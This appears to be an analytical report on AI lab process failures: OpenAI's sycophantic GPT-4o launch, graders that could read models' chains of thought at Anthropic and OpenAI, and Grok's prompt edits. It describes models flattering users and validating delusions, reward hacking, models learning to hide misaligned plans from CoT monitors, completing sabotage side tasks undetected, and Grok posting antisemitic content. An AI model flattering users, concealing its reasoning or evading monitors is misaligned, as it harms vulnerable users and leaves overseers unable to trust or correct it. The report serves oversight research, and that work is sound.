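The first layer, offline evaluations, tests a candidate model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None specifically tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Technical difficulty therefore doesn't explain the gap well, although an early version of OpenAI's test might still have failed to flag this model.

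Experienced model designers also talk to each candidate model, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. Some testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style than about sycophancy. These sessions came closest to catching the fault, but they produced impressions rather than a score.

The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, but sycophancy mainly hurts people who mean no harm. OpenAI did test how its models answered questions about suicide and health. But a model that gives a crisis line number when someone mentions suicide can still encourage that person's delusions in a conversation that never mentions it. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was more relevant to this kind of harm, but the company had not yet made it part of the deployment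 process.

The last layer was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use with those of other users. The thumbs ratings were also used in training, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned what OpenAI had trained it to do. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and testing. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of the candidate model, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

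OpenAI's researchers had reason to be wary of that second result. With a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they had run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but the correlation is a good reason not to treat frequent visits as proof of a better model.

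Monitoring after release had a similar gap. OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. One of the first signs of trouble came in March, when users emailed Altman and other leaders to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

### A warning that did not stop the launch

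OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, though it acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal finding. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters say whether the people who approved the launch had read the channel.

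The launch team knew that expert testers had reservations. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the evaluations and A/B tests looked good. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' judgment. The failure was mainly in the decision itself, and another meeting between the testers and the launch team probably wouldn't have prevented it.

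Incentives may have played a part. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, and delaying HH would have meant holding back a version that raised that rate. But the decision-makers may also have trusted the numbers more than testers' vague doubts. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If most updates drew such doubts and turned out fine, ignoring them was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

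The case still partly fits the prediction that researchers' knowledge doesn't reach the people who decide on launch, because there was no process for bringing the work on emotional reliance into the review. It also partly fits the prediction about properties that no team owns, because OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no test to enforce it. However, the Model Behavior team was responsible for the chatbot's tone, so its problem was more a lack of authority than a lack of ownership. The most reliable remedy in the experiments on teams of AI agents had combined ownership with authority.

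There is less evidence that the fault lay at a boundary between teams. OpenAI doesn't say which teams made the changes or whether they discussed them, so calling the combined rewards an unmatched interface is an outsider's inference. The company does say that it expected the update to be fairly subtle and that its release notes included too little information about the changes. This is consistent with the prediction that people overlook dependencies that seem minor. The evidence isn't only hindsight, because the sparse notes were written before the complaints.

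OpenAI writes that people had also started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company "didn't see as much even a year ago". A flattering answer about someone's marriage or medication matters more than one about a poem, but the launch-blocking tests did not reflect this.

### Making behaviour launch-blocking

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good, which would have covered the April decision. The company also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try an early "alpha" version, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

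The commitment does not specify how strong a tester's impression must be to delay a launch, or who can insist on the delay. The same managers could weigh the same kind of evidence and still launch. The new sycophancy tests are probably more dependable, because a bad score is harder to dismiss than a tester's feeling.

The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful to them.

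### Sycophancy in later models

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, did much better on OpenAI's sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. Training affects a model's answers more than changes to its system prompt do, such as the emergency edit of April 27.

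OpenAI took longer to develop tests for emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model of August 15 with an update of October 3. The tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania did not exist when the August model launched, and OpenAI ran them on that model afterwards. The launch came more than three months after OpenAI had described the gap between its research and its launch review.

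| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better)** | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5: 0.052; GPT-5 with reasoning: 0.040 |
| **Sycophancy in early live tests** | GPT-4o | GPT-5: 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| **Acceptable answers, emotional reliance** | GPT-5, August: 50.7% | GPT-5, October: 97.6% |
| **Acceptable answers, mental health** | GPT-5, August: 27.3% | GPT-5, October: 92.6% |

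The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, and a model usually improves on whatever its developers reward. The live tests are stronger evidence because they used real conversations. Both rows compare GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI withdrew.

OpenAI built the tests in the last two rows around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were bound to be low and don't describe ordinary use. The GPT-5.1 system card explains that such tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians found a smaller improvement, judging that the October model gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance.

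In the same announcement, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing for future models, so this research eventually reached the launch process. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it had at the time.

By 2026 OpenAI tested emotional reliance with simulated users who respond to what the model says, and counted every reply in the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that one of the new models did about as well as its predecessor on emotional reliance but significantly worse on self-harm. Undesirable answers did not increase in live experiments, and the company released the model and promised to keep monitoring it. As in April 2025, good live results outweighed a warning from another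 test. But this time OpenAI had measured how often the model gave bad answers, which is much better evidence of safety than whether users liked its answers.

OpenAI has also started using some behaviour tests to block releases at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had to pass alignment evaluations before employees could widely use it as a coding agent. The company added this requirement because of the model's hacking ability and the Hugging Face incident, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would now stop a sycophantic chatbot. If OpenAI did block a launch over sycophancy, the public might never learn of it.

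Outside researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is increasing across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages about economic and social decisions to 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. Researchers at Stanford University repeated the prompts from papers on 50 known behaviours of language models, using 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger. The different prompts may explain the disagreement, and neither result is specific to OpenAI.

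Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people rated a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. If that holds for ChatGPT, OpenAI could make its models franker without losing users. The result is hard to reconcile with the A/B test of HH, though people may have liked HH for its other improvements, or enjoyed the flattery at first and tired of it later. The experiment used short chats about separate decisions, so it can't show how months of daily flattery affect somebody who is already unwell.

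## Chains of thought exposed to training rewards at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered that the graders scoring their models during training had been able to read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. This fault didn't show in the models' answers, so it was harder to notice than the problem with OpenAI's sycophantic model, which some testers felt was off before its release. Anthropic has disclosed three incidents of exposed chains of thought and blames poor communication for only the first. OpenAI found its own by automatically scanning past training runs.

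### Why a lab may hide reasoning from the reward

A model often writes down what it plans to do. If it writes that it will cheat on a task, a monitor can catch the cheating even when the result looks fine. This works best if training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look good.

Suppose a model can cheat in a way that the grader can't detect from the result. The rewards in this table are invented.

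| What the model does | What it writes first | Reward if the grader sees only the result | Reward if the grader also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solves the task** | A plan to solve it | 8 | 8 |
| **Cheats** | A plan to cheat | 8 | 2 |
| **Cheats** | A plan that looks honest | 8 | 8 |

A model has no reason to disguise its plan from a grader that sees only the result. If the grader also sees the reasoning, training discourages the model from writing about cheating. The model can then either solve the task honestly or cheat without mentioning it, and both earn the same reward. The lab sees fewer plans to cheat in either case, and it can't easily tell which has happened.

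Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Anthropic says it treats its monitors and audits like test data, which researchers keep separate from training data, and doesn't train directly against them. It also avoids training against the chain of thought, though it deliberately made an exception for some examples from earlier models, which it filtered partly by their reasoning.

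Keeping the chain of thought away from the reward doesn't make it fully reliable. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's chain of thought fully shows how it reasons. It claims only that a model probably isn't doing long step-by-step reasoning about something it never writes about. A model might still decide to cheat without writing it down, because that decision takes very little reasoning.

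### Miscommunication about Claude Opus 4

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic drafted a trial report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, and asked METR to review it. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not directly penalized the model for reasoning about things like deception or reward hacking in its chain of thought. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report as a result.

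In the final version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that its training probably discouraged Opus 4 and an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. The company had no strict policy against such training. It also reports "internal miscommunications" about the topic, which came to light only because of METR's questions.

Labs rarely blame communication so openly, but Anthropic doesn't say who misunderstood whom. The misunderstanding could have been between two teams or between managers and everyone else. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a commentary from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, attributes the incident to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training. That would be a somewhat different problem, since more contact between teams doesn't help much if nobody has decided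 what they should be doing.

Exposing the chain of thought to training rewards weakened part of Anthropic's safety argument. The company had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model could learn not to mention a misaligned goal, especially when its reasoning is exposed to rewards. Anthropic had also observed that mentions of reward hacking in the reasoning fell at the same rate as reward hacking in the code. It took this as a sign that the model wasn't just learning to leave reward hacking out of its reasoning. METR found this unconvincing because it isn't obvious what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide its reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

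### Two technical errors

Anthropic moved away from this kind of training in its next models. In a December note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said it was still not training on the chain of thought. In its next major model, the chain of thought was again exposed to training rewards, this time by accident.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a technical error that let the model's reasoning influence its reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (individual attempts at a task). All of these episodes involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse, where a model's private reasoning about whether to help is especially informative. They were also concentrated late in training, which Redwood thinks may give them more influence on the finished model.

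In April, Anthropic disclosed that an error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, at least 800 times the share it had reported for Opus 4.6. The faulty environments were in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though the 8% figure applies only to Mythos Preview.

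| Model | What the company disclosed | Share of episodes | Cause, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4** | Training put some pressure on the reasoning | Not public | No strict policy, and internal miscommunications |
| **Opus 4.6** | The reward considered the reasoning | Under 0.01% | Technical error |
| **Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6** | Reward code could see the reasoning | About 8% for Mythos Preview | A separate technical error |

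The February account of Opus 4.6 was therefore incomplete, which affects how to interpret its test results. In one test, a model has to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic suggested that its recent models' ability to leave such tasks out of their reasoning might come from training on earlier models' reasoning, or from their habit of sometimes thinking aloud in their answers, which do affect the reward. The larger error is another possible cause. The size of the change is uncertain. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably done less well than reported.

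A reward system that receives the chain of thought doesn't necessarily reward or penalize it. A script that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total, for example, would probably give the same score regardless of the reasoning. But Anthropic says that preference models, which score answers by how much people would probably like them, also received the reasoning in some cases. Their scores are more likely to be affected by a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In runs with long chains of thought, the model completed the side task without alerting the monitor about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than those models, so the error may not have contributed to the difference.

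Anthropic tested whether its models write their reasoning in a hidden code. For Opus 4.6, it retrained two copies of the base model, one on original reasoning about mathematics problems and the other on paraphrases that would have largely erased any code. Both did about equally well, and the result for Mythos Preview was similar. This is good evidence against a hidden code in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about whether a model leaves things out, or about office work and computer use, where most of the affected areas were.

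The effects can also persist in later models after the error is fixed. Anthropic begins training each model's reasoning on transcripts from earlier Claude models, and notes that this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The people training a new model therefore depend on decisions that other people made several models ago, possibly without a record of the details.

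### What Anthropic's checks looked for

Anthropic had been checking its environments before training on them. It looked for reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward, and found numerous problems but missed others. It also checked separately for environments that might encourage a model to seek power. As Anthropic describes them, neither check covered what the reward code could read. The company also monitored episodes during training for bad behaviour by the model, but a model can behave well in an environment that shows its reasoning to the grader.

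So this failure boundary was at the edge of what the checks covered. Somebody was inspecting the environments, but for other faults.

Automated checks can also miss part of what they should cover. Anthropic told METR that, for Opus 4.6, its scan for power-seeking incentives had failed to run on 4% of environments. Staff did a basic review of the missed environments, which substantially reduced METR's concern. METR recommended that Anthropic try to defeat its environment scanning to see what gets through.

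The exposed reasoning was one of several errors that Anthropic reports finding in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It doesn't think these errors create significant safety risks for this model, but says the same level of care would not be enough for more powerful ones. It rated the overall risk from misaligned actions as very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

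### Redwood's explanation and the cost of a check

Redwood Research suggests that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the chain of thought by mistake, and that nobody was directly responsible for making sure none did. This is an outsider's guess, which the commentary introduces with the words "wildly speculate", and Anthropic has not confirmed it in its risk update.

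Redwood's estimate of how easily Anthropic could have found the fault is on firmer ground. It thinks that inspecting the exact input to the reward for 100 random samples would probably have been enough for the larger error. If a share *p* of episodes is affected, the chance that *n* random episodes include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode, and would include eight on average. If 0.01% are affected, the chance is about 1%, and a lab would need to sample roughly 30,000 episodes to raise it to 95%. The smaller error was much harder to find this way. It might be better to inspect one episode from every environment, however rarely training uses it. If the fault is in an environment's code, any episode from that environment should show it.

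All of this assumes that the person inspecting the samples knows to look for exposed reasoning. Redwood makes the same point and suspects that miscommunication may have remained a problem. Someone who had never heard that the chain of thought should be kept out of the reward calculation could read all eight affected episodes and find nothing wrong.

Redwood also suggests an automated test that can run at scale. The test would change only the reasoning in a finished episode and score the episode again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader must be using the reasoning. An unchanged reward is less conclusive, because the grader may receive the reasoning without it affecting the reward in that episode.

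Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch faulty environments somewhat reliably before training should have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are guesses by people who haven't seen Anthropic's code, but even if they are ten times too low, the effort would be small for a company of Anthropic's size.

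Redwood argues that the smaller error should have prompted Anthropic to rework its process. Anthropic may not have had much time to do so. It had published the Opus 4.6 system card by February 6, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says that an early version of that model was available to employees on February 24. Much of the model's training had probably happened by then. But Anthropic added new environments after employees had tried the model, so a check introduced in February could still have protected some of the later training, and one introduced during the training of Opus 4.6 could have protected all of it.

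Redwood doesn't treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and thinks the company is more careful with the central parts of its safety plan. Anthropic's risk report relied little on being able to monitor the chain of thought, so preserving that ability wasn't a top priority. This is mostly consistent with Anthropic's own account, although the company's moderate confidence in its monitoring rests partly on evidence that Mythos Preview is bad at hiding what it is doing.

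Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood also doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude models, in his view, write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models. He thinks a bigger cause may be that Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer itself, which is supposed to be scored during training. If he is right, fixing every faulty environment would solve only a small part of the problem.

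### OpenAI's scan of past training runs

In the same commentary, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, and said it had heard that some staff were working hard on this. OpenAI then found that it had made a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect such mistakes automatically, and a scan of earlier training runs showed that some graders had been able to read the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm.

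The graders were language models that read transcripts and scored them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, OpenAI used the faulty grader in 1.5% of episodes. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. A measure of how well monitors can use the chain of thought also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the measure was unaffected, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

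Redwood calls this moderately strong evidence and says it removed about 80% of the extra concern that the discovery would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about small effects in a very large training run. OpenAI found that a grader with access to the reasoning agreed with one without access about as often as two graders without access agreed when their instructions differed slightly. If those two disagree 3% of the time, the comparison could easily miss an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The affected part would then be

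1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens.

Redwood thinks this could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published research on how quickly such training damages the chain of thought.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had, and various properties of the reasoning didn't change. But the experiments didn't test Redwood's main worry, that a model which occasionally mentions a misaligned goal would stop mentioning it. Redwood thinks there is about a 3% chance that OpenAI's models learned to suppress something like this. Redwood saw an early draft of OpenAI's findings, and OpenAI added information in response to its questions. But some of the conclusions depend on evidence OpenAI hasn't shared, and Redwood says they wouldn't convince a reader who assumed the company had published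 only favourable results.

OpenAI's scan is a fix that requires no reorganization. If a program checks every environment, the people who build environments don't all have to talk to the people who monitor reasoning. Companies in other industries also use automated checks in place of some communication. Somebody still has to decide what the program should look for and act on what it finds. The scan came too late for the models OpenAI had already trained, though Redwood thinks it could plausibly prevent this particular mistake in future.

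### Poor communication or a technical mistake

Anthropic's two errors in 2026 and OpenAI's could have a purely technical cause. Somebody may simply have written code that passed too much text to a grader. A single team could have caught this by looking at what its grader received, which counts against the prediction that faults occur mostly where teams' work meets. Two labs making the same mistake also points towards a technical cause. But this doesn't seem to have been a difficult technical problem, given how little effort Redwood thinks a check would have taken. Both labs may also have many groups building environments, and that similarity in organization could explain why they made the same mistake.

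The prediction that people overlook indirect dependencies fits better. An environment with this fault can still give the right scores, so its builder has little reason to notice the problem. The harm falls on whoever later relies on the model's reasoning. For Opus 4, some evidence doesn't depend on hindsight, because Anthropic, before it had investigated properly, told METR that the pressure was negligible.

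If Redwood's guess is right, the case would also support the prediction about properties that no team owns. OpenAI's experience complicates this, because the company apparently had people working hard to protect the chain of thought and the fault still occurred. Those people may not have had the responsibility, or the tools, to check every environment. OpenAI's scan gave the company a tool for doing so.

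The incidents also fit the prediction that new kinds of systems create dependencies that old habits don't reflect. Before models wrote their reasoning separately from their answers, engineers had no reasoning text to keep from the grader. Some engineers may have kept passing graders the full transcript, but neither lab has said this is what happened.

It would help to know whether the three areas affected by the largest incident used the same grading code. Anthropic refers to "a technical error" in the singular, which suggests one mistake in a shared component, perhaps by a single team. If separate groups had each made the mistake in their own code, then probably nobody had told them about the rule or checked that they followed it.

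## Grok's prompt changes of May and July 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI exposed their models' reasoning during training, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, traced two failures in 2025 to the text and code around a finished model. In May its chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, and in July it praised Hitler. Testing the model before launch couldn't have ruled out either failure, because xAI made the changes that caused them when people were already using Grok.

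### An edit that bypassed review

X users can tag Grok in a post to get a public reply. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, an xAI employee changed the system prompt for these replies, according to Newsday (2025). xAI later wrote that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok began bringing up South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. xAI fixed the problem later that day.

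Before the fix, the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had hard-coded them and accidentally made them appear far too often. Her conclusion fits xAI's description, but xAI hasn't published the text of the edit, and CNN reported that the company did not identify the employee.

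xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), it admitted that this process "was circumvented", without explaining how.

xAI's review process had already failed once that year, in February, when an employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change. xAI reversed it after users pointed it out.

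After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions a third measure, a 24-hour team to handle bad answers that automated systems miss.

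### Old instructions come back

The next failure came less than eight weeks later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some code that runs before a request reaches the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update unexpectedly added deprecated instructions, which were no longer supposed to be in use. These instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, to reply "just like a human", and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. In a thread full of hateful posts, Grok therefore produced more hateful posts, and it also called itself "MechaHitler".

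xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of July 8. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Staff then identified the lines responsible through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. xAI deleted the deprecated code and restructured the system around it. Its explanation doesn't say which team wrote the update or whether anyone had reviewed it.

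Another possible cause is xAI's deliberate edit to Grok's public prompt. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The timing favours xAI's explanation, the code update, because the trouble peaked within a day of it. But both sets of instructions push Grok in the same direction, and together they may have been worse than either alone. xAI's ablation results might settle this, but the company has published only its conclusions.

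xAI also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is true of the change itself, but probably not of the result. A model with stronger training against hate speech might have refused to follow the tone of an extremist thread. Musk himself complained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

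### Testing a model and testing a product

The probability that a chatbot gives a particular answer depends on more than its weights:

P(answer | weights, system prompt, thread, question).

A pre-launch test estimates how often a model gives bad answers with one system prompt and a sample of threads and questions. If another group then edits the prompt, the test result applies to a product that people no longer use, even though the weights are the same. OpenAI's launch review in April 2025 at least ended in a decision about the model users would get, whereas a prompt edit can reach users without any such decision.

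Testers can't try every possible prompt in advance. If an editor can keep or delete each line of a 30-line prompt, there are 2³⁰ versions, about a billion, without counting any new lines. It is much easier to test the exact prompt in the complete product after every edit.

Such a test would probably have caught the May fault quickly. If, for illustration, the edit had affected one in five unrelated questions, twenty random questions would have had a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of producing at least one strange answer. The July fault was harder to catch because it depended partly on what other people had written in the thread. A tester who asked only polite questions in empty threads might have missed it.

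A filter on the finished replies can catch some faults regardless of who changed the instructions. On July 8 xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The statement suggests that xAI had no adequate filter for hate speech before then.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists system prompts among the company's safeguards against misuse, so anyone who can edit the prompt can weaken a safeguard. The framework sets two numerical limits for deployment. A system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on a public honesty test. The second limit is loose, and neither test would detect antisemitic posts.

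The framework also presents Grok's public use on X as a way to find risks and respond to them quickly. Public replies make faults easy to see, but they also mean that users may be the first to encounter them.

xAI also used prompt edits to repair faults. In mid-July it edited the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, to fix what Willison (2025) calls "the Hitler surname problem". The new text told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and xAI later added the words "even when asked". Each repair changes the product again, so it needs the same tests as any other edit.

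### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic had a similar gap between model and product in August and September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this loss of quality, which was not a safety incident, to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first fault began on August 5 and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had a much worse experience than the average user. The second fault, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's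 TPU chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The third fault was in how Claude picked its next token. The model gives each candidate a probability, and the software chooses among the most likely ones. Suppose the candidates are "Paris" at 90%, "Lyon" at 6% and "Rome" at 4%. If the software drops "Paris" by mistake, the chances of the other two rise to 60% and 40%, and the answer is wrong even though the model gave the right one a 90% probability. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Engineers removed it on August 26 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a deeper bug.

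Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't show the decline users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss it. The tests also didn't run continuously on the production systems, where routing errors affect responses. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and each fault had different symptoms on different hardware.

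Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent infrastructure changes, and staff didn't immediately suspect that day's traffic change. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and committed to running them continuously on production systems. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) objected that the bigger problem was an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

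Anthropic had another problem of this kind in spring 2026 with its coding product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. The line passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it. Unlike the Grok edit of May 2025, this change had been tested, but the tests were too narrow.

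### Whether the faults lay between groups

These cases only partly support the prediction that faults cluster at the boundaries between teams. In May an employee's edit bypassed review. If the employee did this on purpose, more contact between teams wouldn't have helped, but a technical block on unreviewed edits would have. Separate groups may have tested Grok's model and edited its prompt, but that is a guess, because xAI hasn't described its teams.

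The July fault looks more like a missed dependency. Whoever updated the code apparently didn't know that it would bring back old instructions. Similarly, engineers at Anthropic removed a workaround without knowing what else it did. In both cases the dependency was on earlier work, and the person who knew about it may have left, so better communication between current teams isn't enough to fix the problem. A comment in the code or an automated test would remain after that person leaves.

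Two details from Anthropic fit the prediction better. Anthropic didn't connect complaints to infrastructure changes, possibly because different people handled each, though the company doesn't say so. And one of the Claude Code bugs involved three connected parts of the product and got past multiple human and automated reviews. When Anthropic later had its model Opus 4.7 review the same changes, the model found the bug once it had the code for the related parts. This suggests reviewers can miss this kind of bug because they see too little of the system. But the earlier Opus 4.6 missed it, so the reviewer's ability mattered too.

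The lack of unit tests counts against the prediction, since one team could have written them without talking to anyone.

xAI was a young and comparatively small company with few layers of management, and it still had a gap between testing the model and changing the product. Having fewer people reduces the number of pairs who need to talk, but it can also mean that fewer people stand between an employee's idea and the public. Size isn't the only possible explanation, because Musk also wanted Grok to be less "woke" than its rivals, and the July 4 edit followed from that.

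### xAI's promises after 2025

xAI did publish its prompts, but not completely. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that one of the lines blamed for the July incident wasn't in the published history, and urged xAI to replace its manual process with automatic updates. Publishing was still more than most rivals did. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed only xAI and Anthropic, out of eight companies, as sharing the system prompts of their leading models.

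That practice seems to have lapsed. SpaceXAI, as the company is now called, last updated its collection of Grok prompts on GitHub on November 18, 2025, although it was still updating other projects there in September 2026. It had released a new model in July 2026, so the published prompts were probably out of date.

xAI's promise to review prompt edits is harder to judge from outside. The July 2025 fault came through a code update, which a check on prompt edits may not have covered. None of the later incidents below is known to involve an unreviewed prompt edit, so the new checks may have worked. The monitoring team did less well in its first big test. The July update was live overnight before xAI noticed the replies, and it stayed live for hours afterwards.

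| Date | What Grok did | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Late 2025 to early 2026** | Edited photos of real people, including children, to undress them | It complied with users' requests |
| **August 2026** | Made false accusations against Musk and called for his assassination | It repeated text that users had put in their X profiles |
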